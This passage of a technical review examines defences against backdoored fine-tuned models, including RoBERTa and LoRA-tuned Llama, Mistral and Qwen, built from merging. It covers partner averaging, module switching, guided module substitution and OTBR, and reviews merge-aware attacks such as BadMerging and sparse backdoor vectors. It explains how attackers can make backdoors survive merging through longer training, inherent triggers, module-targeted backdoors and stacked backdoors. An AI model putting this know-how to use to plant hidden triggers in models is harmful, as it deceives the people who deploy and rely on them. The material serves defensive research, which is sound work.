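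- BadMerging, the merge-aware attack from 2024, had an ASR of 34.9% on CIFAR-100 in Pawlak and colleagues' merge of six models and 27.3% in their merge of ten. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, it had 97.0% with six and 84.0% with ten.

Nine clean partners for the same task were therefore not enough against an attacker who had prepared for the merge. Against ordinary data poisoning, three to five partners removed most of the backdoor's effect in nearly all of the experiments described here. Averaging takes little compute, so a defender has little reason to use fewer partners than the supply of suitable models allows.

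### When the suspect model trained for longer

Arora and colleagues trained benign and backdoored SST-2 models for 3, 6 and 9 epochs (passes through the training data), then merged each backdoored model with one benign partner in all nine combinations of training length. Merging worked less well whenever the backdoored model had trained for longer than the benign one. The worst result, an ASR of 67.3%, came from merging a backdoored model trained for 9 epochs with a benign one trained for 3.

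They checked whether this was also a problem for larger merges. Six models with three possible training lengths each give 729 combinations, and they tested 200 of these, chosen at random. The ASR varied somewhat but stayed far below the undefended models' ASR, and they concluded that the method's effectiveness "is independent of the training footsteps".

This conclusion is too strong. A random sample shows what happens when training lengths differ by accident, but an attacker can deliberately train for longer. For any given attack, only one of the 729 combinations has the suspect at 9 epochs and all five partners at 3, and a random sample of 200 has about a one-in-four chance of including it. The results support the weaker claim that several partners of mixed training length usually compensate for one model that trained for longer.

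The most likely explanation is that longer training makes the suspect's update larger, so it outweighs the partner's in the average. *DisTaC* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in clean models. It measures an update by its norm, the length of the task vector, which depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps and other routine settings. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the task vectors of the paper's image models five to seven times longer. When only one of eight models in a merge had such a long task vector, every merge method tested lost accuracy, by up to 14%.

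They also give a simple calculation for two task vectors at right angles to each other. If δ is the length of the shorter vector divided by that of the longer one, the cosine similarities between their sum and the two vectors are

$$\cos(\tau_{\text{sum}}, \tau_{\text{long}}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}, \qquad \cos(\tau_{\text{sum}}, \tau_{\text{short}}) = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. If two task vectors are at right angles and equally long, the merged update has a similarity of 0.71 to each. If one is five times longer, the merged update has a similarity of 0.98 to the longer vector and 0.20 to the shorter one, so it points almost entirely in the longer vector's direction. Models for the same task do not fit the right-angle assumption very well. Pawlak and colleagues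 measured similarities of about 0.55 between the task vectors of such models, so the effect should be milder for a defender who follows Arora and colleagues' procedure.

Yoshida and colleagues also found that models that give cautious predictions merge badly, which may matter here. Training with label smoothing, which teaches a model to put slightly less than full confidence in the correct label, reduced the accuracy of merges by up to 24%. In the toy example, a cautious partner has a small clean margin m. If longer training makes a model's scores more extreme, it could increase s in the suspect while a briefly trained partner still has a small m. No experiment has separated the effect of more extreme scores from the effect of the larger update.

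A third possibility is that longer training takes the models out of the range where averaging weights averages their features. This seems less likely. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning epochs between 0 and 20 and found little effect on Cross-Task Linearity. The length of the base model's training before fine-tuning mattered more.

Whatever the exact mechanism, the attacker partly controls how many partners a defender needs. The attacker chooses the suspect model's training length and settings, which affect s, and doubling s doubles the number of models required. This requires no knowledge of the merge. A careless publisher could even raise the number by accident, by training for many epochs on a poisoned public dataset.

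The defender can measure the length of each task vector because the base weights are public, and a suspect whose vector is several times longer than the others should get a smaller coefficient. *Task Alignment* (2026) uses a simple version of this as a baseline for merging image models, rescaling every task vector to the length of the shortest before averaging. Yoshida and colleagues likewise recommend shrinking the longer vector instead of stretching the shorter one. They warn that shrinking alone can badly damage that model's skill, which they restore with further training on unlabelled data. A defender should need this training less if the partners all do the suspect's task, since they supply the same skill. However, neither paper tested rescaling against backdoors, and a task vector of normal length is not evidence that a model is clean.

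### Selecting partners

A partner must share the suspect's base model as well as its architecture, because otherwise their weights do not correspond. Publishers normally name the base model. If they do not, the defender can compare the two models' weights. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so a partner from another base will have weights much further from the suspect's.

A partner must have the same output labels as the suspect, in the same order. If output 0 means "negative" in the suspect and "positive" in the partner, the partner has a negative clean margin and helps the attacker. Running a few dozen ordinary examples through each partner separately will reveal this. The same check shows whether the partner answers confidently and correctly on the suspect's kind of text. The IMDB result suggests this is worth knowing before relying on a single partner.

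Partners' training should be comparable to the suspect's, meaning that no partner's task vector is much shorter than the suspect's. Matching the suspect's training length is safer than choosing partners that trained for much longer. *Model Merging* reports that models trained to convergence merged no better than models trained for one epoch, and that long training moves models further apart. That result is about combining different tasks, so it may not apply to partners for the same task.

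The hardest condition to verify is that the partners don't share the suspect's backdoor. In the first toy example, a second model with the same trigger raises the number of models required from three to six. Partners trained on the suspect's dataset are the most likely to share its backdoor, although they are otherwise the best partners. This is a good reason to accept models trained on other data, such as the Yelp and Amazon models, despite the small loss of accuracy.

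Two of the eight Hugging Face models that Arora and colleagues used came from the same account and had almost identical names, so they may well have shared training data. Models from different publishers can also share an origin. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment* counts more than 160 merged derivatives of a single language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on Hugging Face, and a partner from such a family may already contain the suspect. If one of two partners is an equal mix of the suspect and another model, the suspect's real coefficient in the average of all three models is 1/2 instead of 1/3, the same dilution that a single independent partner would give.

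## Swapping modules when only one or two partners exist

After checking partners for a shared base, matching labels and an independent origin, a defender may have only one or two left. Plain averaging with a single partner often leaves an ASR of 40% or more. Two methods try to lower the ASR further by copying whole blocks of the partner's weights unchanged into the suspect model: Module Switching Defense (Li and colleagues, ICLR 2026) and Guided Module Substitution, introduced in *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2025).

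Both methods work on modules, the large weight matrices inside each layer. A transformer layer has six: the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention block, and two matrices in the feed-forward block. For a backdoor to work, some modules must respond to the trigger and later ones must turn that response into the target label. Li and colleagues call this route a shortcut. They argue that it usually runs through particular modules, which are rarely the same in two backdoored models.

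Suppose an early module in the suspect model responds to the trigger with a strength of 4, and a later module multiplies that response by 3. The trigger then shifts the output by 12 toward the target label. Averaging with a benign model halves both numbers and leaves a shift of 2 × 1.5 = 3, which is still enough to change the prediction if the correct label leads by 2 on clean input. Taking either module from the benign model instead reduces the shift to zero, because the shortcut works only when both modules are present.

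The example works only because the shortcut needs both modules. If each module pushed toward the target label independently, replacing one would leave the other at full strength, and swapping would have no general advantage over averaging.

### What the two-layer theorem proves

Li and colleagues support the idea with an analysis of a network that has two layers, W₁ and W₂, and no activation function between them. Fine-tuning changes the layers by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, so the network's output for an input x becomes

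$$(W_2+\Delta W_2)(W_1+\Delta W_1)x = (S+B)x$$

$$S = W_2W_1, \qquad B = W_2\,\Delta W_1+\Delta W_2\,W_1+\Delta W_2\,\Delta W_1$$

S is the semantic part, which comes from pre-training, and B is the backdoor part. Li and colleagues drop the last term of B. In their measurements on the key and query matrices of RoBERTa-large, this term was less than 4% of the size of the other two terms together.

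With two fine-tuned models i and j, a defender can average both layers or take one layer from each. Swapping gives two candidates, ij (first layer from i, second from j) and ji. Theorem 1 concerns the distance D between a merged model's output and the output of each source model. It says that averaging ends up no farther from the two sources than the candidates do on average:

$$\|D^{\text{wag},i}\|+\|D^{\text{wag},j}\| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|D^{ij,i}\|+\|D^{ij,j}\|+\|D^{ji,i}\|+\|D^{ji,j}\|\Big)$$

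The proof is short. Let a be the difference between the two models' outputs that comes from their first layers, and b the difference that comes from their second layers:

$$a = W_2(\Delta W_1^j-\Delta W_1^i)x, \qquad b = (\Delta W_2^j-\Delta W_2^i)W_1x$$

The two source outputs differ by a + b. The averaged model's output is halfway between them, so its total distance to the two sources is ‖a + b‖. Each candidate differs from one source by a and from the other by b, so its total distance is ‖a‖ + ‖b‖. By the triangle inequality, ‖a + b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖, so the averaged model's total distance is no larger than any candidate's, which completes the proof.

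This result is weak because any network, even one with random weights, would satisfy the inequality in place of the candidates. The averaged output lies on the straight line between the two source outputs, so no point has a smaller total distance to both. The suspect model has the same total as the average, since its distance is zero from itself and ‖a + b‖ from the partner. The measure therefore gives averaging the same score as leaving the suspect model unchanged, which makes it a poor guide to the ASR. Part of the problem is that the distance counts movement away from a benign partner as progress.

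The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one candidate, because both have the same total, ‖a‖ + ‖b‖. Li and colleagues use the theorem to argue that at least one candidate diverges more than the average does, and that the defender should therefore select the right one. In the linear case, however, either both candidates diverge more than the average or neither does.

The algebra contains a better argument for selection. If the term ΔW₂ΔW₁ is dropped, the backdoor parts of the two candidates have the same sum as those of the two sources. The trigger's average effect over the candidates therefore equals its effect in the plain average, so one candidate is usually better than the plain average and the other worse. But the dropped term represents a shortcut that needs both layers, as in the example above, and it may be large on triggered inputs even though it is small across the whole matrix.

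Li and colleagues also simulated 1,000 pairs of two-layer networks, with and without activation functions. The outputs of the swapped networks pointed farther from the backdoor's direction than those of the averaged networks, and stayed close to the semantic part. However, the simulated backdoors were random numbers, so tests on trained models are more relevant evidence.

### Choosing a pattern and a candidate

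RoBERTa-large has 24 layers and therefore 144 modules. With two source models there are 2¹⁴⁴ ways to fill these positions. Li and colleagues give each pattern a score that depends only on the architecture:

$$F = -A_{\text{intra}}-A_{\text{cons}}-A_{\text{res}}-B_{\text{bal}}+R_{\text{div}}$$

- A_intra counts neighbouring modules in the same layer that come from the same model, such as its query and key matrices.
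- A_cons counts directly connected modules in consecutive layers that come from the same model.
- A_res does the same for modules linked by residual connections, which carry information past intermediate layers. A link counts half as much for each additional layer it spans.
- B_bal penalises patterns that take more of any module type from one model than from the other.
- R_div rewards patterns for using many different arrangements across the layers.

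An evolutionary search then looks for a high-scoring pattern. It starts from random patterns, repeatedly makes a small change to one of the better ones, and discards those with the lowest scores. Two million generations took 2.6 hours on a desktop processor for two models and 4.3 hours for four. The search uses neither data nor the models' weights, so a defender needs to run it only once per architecture. Li and colleagues reused their RoBERTa-large pattern for BERT-large and DeBERTa-v3-large, which have the same layout. Applying a finished pattern takes 16 seconds.

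The choice of pattern has a large effect on the ASR. When Li and colleagues stopped the search early, the resulting pattern scored −94.2 and left an ASR of 39.4% in a merge of a benign model with a BadNet model, no better than plain averaging. The full search found a pattern that scored −75.0 and left an ASR of 12.2%. The individual rules are less reliable guides. Leaving out the rule about consecutive layers raised the average ASR by 10 to 25 points in three tests, but leaving out the rule about neighbours in one layer lowered it by 10.7 points in one of them.

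Each pattern for two models gives two candidates, since either model can take either role. The defender chooses between them with 20 to 50 clean examples per class:

1. For each source model, and for their plain average, start with a random input and adjust it until the model predicts a given class. Record the model's final-layer features for this artificial input, and repeat for every class.
2. Compare these features with those of clean examples from the other classes. The class with the largest total difference across the models is the suspected target.
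3. Run clean examples from the other classes through each candidate. Keep the candidate whose features are farthest from the artificial features that the averaged model produced for the suspected target.

The first two steps are based on the idea that a backdoored model puts unusual weight on its trigger. The input that most easily makes it predict the target class may therefore resemble the trigger more than any real example. Selection takes less than a minute.

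Selection accounts for most of the benefit. Across six pairs of backdoored SST-2 models, the chosen candidates had an average ASR of 32.4% and the rejected ones 41.9%, compared with 40.2% for plain averaging. A defender who picked a candidate at random would expect about 37.2%, which is only three points better than averaging and close to what the linear algebra predicts.

The choice is also somewhat noisy. With 20 clean examples per class instead of 50, the average attack success rate rose from 22.0% to 27.1% for one pair of RoBERTa-large models and fell from 34.1% to 30.3% for another.

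### Results with two models

The table gives the average ASR, in percent, for merges of two RoBERTa-large models on SST-2. When both models have backdoors, each figure is the mean over the two triggers. Hidden Killer is the syntactic attack from the earlier experiments.

| Models merged | Plain averaging | TIES | DARE | Module switching | Benign baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet and InsertSent | 31.9 | 52.9 | 47.1 | 22.0 | 3.2 |
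| BadNet and LWS | 62.2 | 77.1 | 61.4 | 40.4 | 8.5 |
| BadNet and Hidden Killer | 46.4 | 63.6 | 41.9 | 34.1 | 10.3 |
| InsertSent and LWS | 29.2 | 50.3 | 37.9 | 25.8 | 7.5 |
| InsertSent and Hidden Killer | 20.5 | 38.3 | 33.9 | 19.4 | 9.4 |
| LWS and Hidden Killer | 51.1 | 66.8 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 14.7 |
| Benign and BadNet | 39.3 | 69.2 | 43.2 | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| Benign and InsertSent | 5.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
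| Benign and LWS | 43.3 | 60.7 | 72.3 | 39.0 | 12.8 |
| Benign and Hidden Killer | 24.9 | 30.0 | 38.2 | 25.5 | 16.5 |

Switching helps most in merges that include a BadNet model. Li and colleagues repeated the ten merges on AG News and on MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Switching lowered the mean ASR from 35.4% to 27.5% on SST-2, from 49.2% to 44.8% on MNLI and from 47.6% to 38.7% on AG News. It did better than plain averaging in 24 of the 30 cases, and the six where it did worse all involved LWS or Hidden Killer. When a benign model was merged with a Hidden Killer model, switching did worse on every dataset, though sometimes only slightly. On AG News, the ASR for that merge was 48.0% with switching and 36.4% with averaging.

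One possible explanation, which Li and colleagues do not test, is that a rare word affects few modules, while a change of sentence structure or many small substitutions affect the representation of the whole input. Swapping modules in one place cannot break a shortcut that runs through most of the network.

Most of the remaining attack success rates (ASRs) are far above the baseline. On AG News, a clean model has an ASR of 1.9% for BadNet, but merging a benign model with a BadNet model by switching left it at 46.4%. Switching therefore works better than averaging for a defender with one partner, but one partner still isn't enough.

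TIES did worse than plain averaging in all 30 text merges, so its poor result when merging a benign model with a BadNet model was typical. The two methods did about equally well on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer.

A different problem with DARE is that it can remove one backdoor and leave the other, which the averages don't show. When Li and colleagues used it to merge an InsertSent and an LWS model on AG News, the ASR was 1.2% for LWS and 99.6% for InsertSent. The merge had apparently kept one model's behaviour almost unchanged. A defender who didn't know the triggers couldn't see this, since accuracy was 95.4%. DARE also needed a new search of about 2.5 hours for every pair of models.

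For images, switching showed its clearest gain over averaging in the merge of a BadNet model with one that carried PhysicalBA, an attack meant for triggers on physical objects. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 39.6% with averaging and 18.5% with switching, against a benign baseline of about 10%. All four merge methods gave the two attacks the same ASR to within 0.1 points, which suggests that the triggers were nearly identical. If so, averaging would not dilute the backdoor, because both models contributed the same one. In the other nine CIFAR-10 merges, the ASR with switching was at most 0.1 points higher than with averaging, but averaging was already close to the baseline in four of them.

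Switching lowered accuracy by less than a point on the text datasets, compared with averaging. The drop was larger on TinyImageNet, an image dataset with 200 classes, where accuracy fell from 88.2% with averaging to 84.2% with switching in one merge, and from 88.5% to 84.8% in another.

Switching modules may not beat averaging when little of the training data is poisoned. Most of the text experiments poisoned 20% of the data, far more than a cautious attacker would need. Li and colleagues write that switching also consistently beats averaging at lower rates, but their own figures for 1% poisoning do not support this. At that rate, switching did slightly better in two merges and worse in the third, where the ASR was 50.9% after switching and 42.8% after averaging. The mean ASR over the three merges was 46.4% for switching and 45.4% for averaging.

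The advantage also nearly disappears with a second partner. In four merges of three backdoored SST-2 models, plain averaging left a mean ASR of 14.3% and switching left 13.8%. Both are less than half the ASR that switching left with two backdoored models. A defender should therefore put more effort into finding a second independent partner than into running the search. With two good partners, there is little reason to choose switching over the plain average.

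### Colluding models and known patterns

More partners do not help if they share a backdoor. Li and colleagues tested this by merging four models, two with one backdoor and two with another. For BadNet and InsertSent, the mean ASR was 31.9% after averaging and 20.5% after switching. The corresponding figures were 62.2% and 55.7% for BadNet and LWS, and 46.4% and 33.3% for BadNet and Hidden Killer.

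The averaging figures match those for the corresponding two-model merges to within rounding. This suggests that each pair was two copies of one model, since averaging two copies of A with two copies of B is the same as averaging A with B. If so, the experiment mostly repeats the earlier one with a different pattern for switching between two models. Models trained separately on the same poisoned dataset would have different weights, and their shortcuts might or might not lie in the same modules, so switching could work better or worse against them than it did against copies.

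In a related test, both models had the BadNet trigger but opposite target labels. Switching lowered the mean ASR from 40.2% to 27.4%. This case is easier to defend against than collusion because the two backdoors conflict.

An attacker who knows which modules the defender will take from the suspect model is a more serious threat, because they can confine the backdoor to those modules so that it survives the swap. Li and colleagues trained a BadNet model this way against one pattern, then defended with two other patterns found by running the search from different random starts. When they merged this model with an InsertSent model, the ASR for the BadNet trigger was 59.8% with plain averaging, 21.3% with one new pattern and 57.5% with the other. With an ordinary BadNet model, the same two patterns had given ASRs of 39.0% and 39.4%.

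So a fresh pattern may work well or hardly better than averaging, and the defender cannot tell which. Li and colleagues point out that their three patterns agree in only 10 of 144 positions. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the defender may select either a pattern or its mirror image, in which the two models are exchanged, and if one rarely agrees with the pattern the attacker expects, the other often does.

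Li and colleagues plan to release the patterns they found, so a defender should assume attackers know them and run a new search, which takes a few hours of processor time. A new search protects against an attacker who targets one pattern, but not necessarily against one who prepares for merging in general. The defence is also only for classifiers, since Li and colleagues did not test models that generate text.

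### Guided Module Substitution

Module switching uses the same pattern for every suspect model. Tong and colleagues instead measure which of the suspect's modules seem to matter for the backdoor. They assume a different defender, a company that trained a model on untrusted data, discovered the backdoor after deployment, and still has at least a small part of the training data, such as 1%.

The method uses two samples from that data. The first is random and serves as a rough clean set, although in the main experiments about 20% of it was poisoned. The second contains the examples on which the suspect model is most confident, because poisoned examples often produce unusually confident predictions. Neither sample requires any knowledge of the trigger. The method then looks for the combination of modules with the highest value of

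$$(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{asr}}+\alpha\,(1-\Delta_{\text{acc}})$$

where Δ_asr is how far the score on the suspicious sample falls, Δ_acc is how much accuracy on the rough clean sample falls, and α sets the balance between the two. The default is 0.4, which slightly favours removing the backdoor.

The search begins with every layer's modules taken from the partner. Each round tries restoring from the suspect either all the remaining modules of one type, such as the key matrices, or one complete layer. The search keeps the change that scores best and stops after five rounds without a new best. A 24-layer model has at most 30 options per round, and the search takes about four minutes on one graphics processor.

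Tong and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa-large with one partner per task, trained on related data: IMDB reviews for SST-2, abusive tweets for OLID, the sentence-pair dataset SNLI for MNLI, and BBC news articles for AG News. The table gives the ASR in percent for LWS and Hidden Killer, the two attacks that other defences handled worst.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Plain averaging | Guided substitution | Partner alone | Benign baseline |
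|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, LWS | 98.0 | 58.8 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| SST-2, Hidden Killer | 96.5 | 56.2 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 16.5 |
| OLID, LWS | 94.5 | 63.1 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 45.6 |
| OLID, Hidden Killer | 100.0 | 68.2 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 53.6 |
| MNLI, LWS | 96.0 | 77.9 | 14.0 | 25.3 | 26.4 |
| MNLI, Hidden Killer | 99.9 | 80.5 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 36.9 |
| AG News, LWS | 99.6 | 78.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
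| AG News, Hidden Killer | 100.0 | 90.9 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

These results are much better than those from averaging with one partner, and the ASR is below the benign baseline on SST-2 and MNLI, though not on OLID. Tong and colleagues claim an improvement of at least 25 points over all other defences on these two attacks, but Z-Defense left an ASR of only 53.9% against Hidden Killer on OLID.

TIES also did poorly here, leaving attack success rates of 93.5% for LWS and 88.8% for Hidden Killer on SST-2. It beat plain averaging on OLID, however, with rates of 57.5% and 65.3%.

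Plain averaging is too easy a comparison, however. The search starts from the modules of a partner that has no backdoor, so the method should also be compared with simply deploying that partner. For the LWS models, guided substitution produced a merged model that was more accurate than the partner on SST-2 (91.7% against 89.1%), MNLI (86.5% against 84.1%) and AG News (91.7% against 70.2%), and equally accurate on OLID (84.4%). The gain on AG News is impressive, since the partner was poor at the task and the merged model scored only 2.8 points below the suspect. On the other three datasets, a defender with a partner known to be clean would gain under three points of accuracy by merging.

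The method also worked on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, three larger language models fine-tuned with LoRA. Tong and colleagues exchanged the small matrices that LoRA adds. On SST-2, the ASR fell to between 3.8% and 16.4% for LWS and between 5.3% and 15.0% for Hidden Killer. Accuracy was between 91.1% and 93.0%.

A defender usually doesn't know whether the partner is clean. Tong and colleagues report that a backdoored partner also works, unless it has both the same kind of attack and the same trigger. A BadNet model merged with a Hidden Killer partner had an ASR of 4.5% for the BadNet trigger and an accuracy of 95.3%. With a partner that had the same BadNet trigger, no arrangement of modules lowered the ASR from 100%.

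But these tests measure only the suspect's trigger. The search starts with all of the partner's modules in place and has no sample that would reveal the partner's backdoor, so the merged model may have lost the suspect's backdoor and acquired the partner's. Li and colleagues' tests are stricter in this respect because they measure both triggers. Until someone measures both for guided substitution, the partner should come from a source that the defender trusts more than the suspect's source.

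The method can work even when much of the supposedly clean sample is poisoned. On AG News, it still removed the backdoor when 70% of the sample was poisoned, but failed at 80%, with an ASR of 99.75%. On SST-2, it worked even at 90%, though accuracy fell to 89.1%, about the same as the partner's. With no poisoned examples, the ASR on SST-2 was 4.7% and accuracy was 88.3%, slightly worse than the partner alone. Without some poisoned data, the method has little basis for choosing which modules to swap and mostly returns the partner.

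For defenders who downloaded the suspect model and have never seen its training data, Tong and colleagues suggest reusing a swap pattern found on another model for the same task. On SST-2, a pattern found for BadNet left an attack success rate of 22.3% when they applied it to LWS and 13.2% when they applied it to Hidden Killer. These rates are higher than those from a full search but far lower than those from averaging with the same partner.

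Tong and colleagues also tested whether their method removes a backdoor or only suppresses it, by fine-tuning cleaned models on 0.1% of the original poisoned training set. The ASR of the model cleaned by guided substitution rose from 3.8% to 11.9%. For a model that had never had the backdoor, it rose from 4.1% to 9.5%, so the cleaned model had retained little of the backdoor. The averaged model's ASR rose from 84.4% to 98.2%, but averaging had barely weakened the backdoor before fine-tuning, so this result is weak evidence of how averaging performs with enough partners.

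### Using the model's own pruned copy

A defender may have neither a partner nor any data. For this case, *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR), which makes a partner from the suspect model.

OTBR begins with what Lin and colleagues call random unlearning, which needs neither clean nor poisoned data. They found that the neurons whose weights change most during random unlearning tend to be those that change most when a model unlearns actual poisoned examples, so the changes roughly show where the backdoor is. Pruning neurons based on these changes removes the backdoor but also some of the model's skill. To recover that skill, OTBR fuses the pruned copy with the original backdoored model.

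In an ablation in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, fusing the pruned model directly with the original backdoored model preserved accuracy but also kept the backdoor. OTBR avoids this by first aligning the two models' neurons with optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The weight changes from random unlearning guide the alignment. When Lin and colleagues used a uniform or random distribution instead, the defence performed poorly.

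Lin and colleagues report success against seven attacks on three datasets, and better results than earlier methods, including some that use data. OTBR also avoids the risk of importing a second backdoor, since every weight comes from the suspect model or its pruned copy. However, the repair depends on the map, because a neuron that OTBR fails to identify has no clean counterpart to replace it. Module switching and guided substitution can replace a compromised module with one from a model that never learned the trigger.

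## When the attacker expects the merge

Most of the backdoors in the earlier experiments came from attackers who expected people to use the model by itself. The argument that merging dilutes a backdoor depends on three assumptions. The first is that these attackers tune the backdoor for a model at full weight, so it fades when the merging coefficient falls. The second is that attackers behind different models work independently, so their backdoors do not reinforce each other. The third is that any harm is already present in the suspect model, so merging can only reduce it.

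Since 2024, researchers have built attacks that break each of these assumptions. With one exception, the attacker controls a single model and knows the public base model, but not the partner models, the merge method or the coefficients.

### A backdoor that survives a small coefficient

BadMerging, which Zhang, Chi and colleagues presented at the security conference CCS in October 2024, breaks the first assumption. They worked with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with the text of each class name. Each merge combined six models, one per task. The malicious model covered either CIFAR-100 or a 100-class part of ImageNet, and the five clean models covered cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets.

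The table gives the ASR in percent when the malicious model is the one for CIFAR-100. Surgery adds a small correcting module to a model merged with AdaMerging. In the last row, the merge included a clean CIFAR-100 model, and only the test images carried BadMerging's trigger.

| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
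| Dynamic Backdoor | 100 | 20.9 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 28.3 | 16.0 |
| BadMerging | 100 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| BadMerging's trigger, honest model | 0.5 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 42.2 | 23.2 | 11.5 |

The first two rows support dilution, and two other existing attacks reached at most 8.4% after merging. Dynamic Backdoor, which optimises its trigger during training, reached 28.3% under AdaMerging, still a drop of more than 70 points. Zhang, Chi and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they write in their introduction that existing attacks all stay below 20%.

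To see why, they plotted the features of triggered images while varying the malicious model's coefficient. At a coefficient of 1, the features clustered tightly in the region that CLIP assigns to the target class. As the coefficient fell, each image's features moved steadily back towards the region for its real content. At a typical coefficient of 0.3, most had left the target region.

BadMerging keeps the features inside the target region along most of this path. Its trigger pushes images towards the target class even when the malicious model's coefficient is zero, and the push grows as the coefficient rises. In the toy calculation for partner models, averaging n models shrinks the trigger's effect from s to s/n. Part of BadMerging's effect does not shrink because it comes from the base weights, which every merge includes in full.

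The attack barely reduces accuracy. Under task arithmetic, the merged model averaged 76.4% over the six tasks, compared with 76.5% for a merge of clean models.

All the figures in the table are for on-task attacks, in which the target class belongs to the attacker's own task. In an off-task attack, the target class belongs to another contributor's task. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-100, which has no road signs, can make the merged model classify a speed limit sign as a stop sign. This is possible because people who fine-tune CLIP normally leave the text encoder unchanged, so each class name has the same position in every contributed model's feature space. The attacker needs the name of the target class and a few pictures of it (five in the experiments), but does not need to know the other classes.

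Off-task attacks worked nearly as well as on-task ones. When the CIFAR-100 model was malicious, the merged model classified 92.9% to 99.1% of triggered road signs as stop signs, depending on the merge method. When the target class was a car, the Acura RL, the ASR was 89.2% to 96.3%. A defender who tests each contribution only on its declared task would therefore miss the outputs that the attacker targets. There may be many such outputs, since a malicious model with 15 backdoors still had an average ASR of 96.5% after merging.

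### Triggers that already work on the base model

Pawlak and colleagues call a trigger "inherent" if the attacker found it by searching for a pattern that misleads the base model. An "injected" trigger is an arbitrary pattern, such as a white square, that has no effect on a model until someone trains the model to respond to it. Inherent triggers exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training, so they exist even in a model nobody has poisoned. Pawlak and colleagues consider inherent triggers the underlying problem, because merging requires a shared base model and anyone with its weights can search it for such patterns.

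The last row of the table shows how much of BadMerging's success comes from this weakness. With no malicious model in the merge, the trigger still worked on between 11.5% and 52.3% of images. These rates are the proper benign baseline for the attack, and they are far above the 0.3% or less that Zhang, Chi and colleagues list for merges without an attack. Under TIES, the trigger already worked about half the time, and the malicious weights raised its success rate by 47 percentage points.

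Zhang, Chi and colleagues also tried the trigger on merges of the five other models, without any CIFAR-100 model, and the ASR was between 95.9% and 98.3%. They present this as evidence that the trigger carries over from the base model to merged models. Comparing this result with the last row of the table is more useful to a defender, because it shows that adding one honest CIFAR-100 model under task arithmetic lowered the ASR from 96.4% to 18.2%. Honest training for the target task seems to repair much of the weakness, and models for other tasks hardly affect it.

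The likely reason is that updates for different tasks are largely unrelated. The average cosine similarity between the task vectors in these experiments was only 0.042. Pawlak and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested inherent triggers on merges of clean models. The triggers weakened as they added more models for the same task, but not as they added more models for different tasks. This is probably the main reason BadMerging survived so much better in their six-model merges when the other models were for different tasks.

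A clean model for the target task helps less against off-task attacks. The merges in the Acura RL experiment contained a clean car model, but the trigger alone still succeeded on 29.4% to 57.5% of the car images. Screening the contributed models cannot find this part of the attack because none of them contains it. A defender would have to use a more robust base model or filter the inputs.

Inherent triggers also weaken the second assumption, that independent attackers do not help each other. Pawlak and colleagues found that backdoor vectors for inherent triggers had cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72, compared with 0.39 to 0.47 for BadNets. Adding one such vector to a model raised the ASR of another attack's trigger. The effect was strong when the two attacks differed only in random seed or patch position, and weaker when they had different target classes or tasks.

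So two attackers who have never been in contact could strengthen each other's backdoors if they searched the same base model and chose the same target. Arora and colleagues merged five backdoored models but did not test this, because the triggers had nothing in common. The similarity may also help defenders, since subtracting a known backdoor vector can weaken an unknown one.

### Ten models for the same task

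Dilution should work best when one malicious model joins many clean models for the same task. Pawlak and colleagues tested this case with merges of six models (a coefficient of about 0.2 each) and ten models (0.1 each). Their own attack, the Sparse Backdoor Vector (SBV), combines several backdoors into a stronger one. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over five target classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, six models | CIFAR-100, ten models | ImageNet, six models | ImageNet, ten models |
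|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| BadNets, strengthened as an SBV | 100 | 12.2 | 100 | 29.5 |
| BadMerging | 34.9 | 27.3 | 97.0 | 84.0 |
| BadMerging, strengthened as an SBV | 100 | 97.2 | 100 | 99.99 |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on averaging. BadNets is the simplest attack, and its trigger has no effect on the base model. Merging six models removes the ordinary version completely but leaves the strengthened version at 100% ASR. Ordinary BadNets therefore had a low ASR as much because the attacker hadn't prepared for the merge as because of the merge itself.

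The same row shows that dilution still works to some extent. Merging ten models instead of six lowered the strengthened BadNets attack's ASR on CIFAR-100 from 100% to 12.2%. This fits the idea that a trigger must exceed a threshold to work, and that the four extra clean models brought it below the threshold for most images. The ASR varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so a defender could not rely on it staying near 12%.

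Nine clean partners were far too few to stop the strengthened BadMerging attack. In a merge of ten CIFAR-100 models, the ASR was 27.3% with one backdoor and rose to 55.1%, 79.7%, 92.0% and 97.2% as the attacker combined two, three, four and five. Each additional backdoor requires more training, but that is probably easier for the attacker than finding suitable partners is for the defender.

Accuracy is again no help in detecting the attack, since the merge of ten CIFAR-100 models scored 89.7% both with and without the strongest attack. Comparing the lengths of the task vectors might work better, because a backdoor that accumulates the effects of several others probably makes its model's task vector unusually long. An attacker could shrink the vector to avoid this check, but that would weaken the attack.

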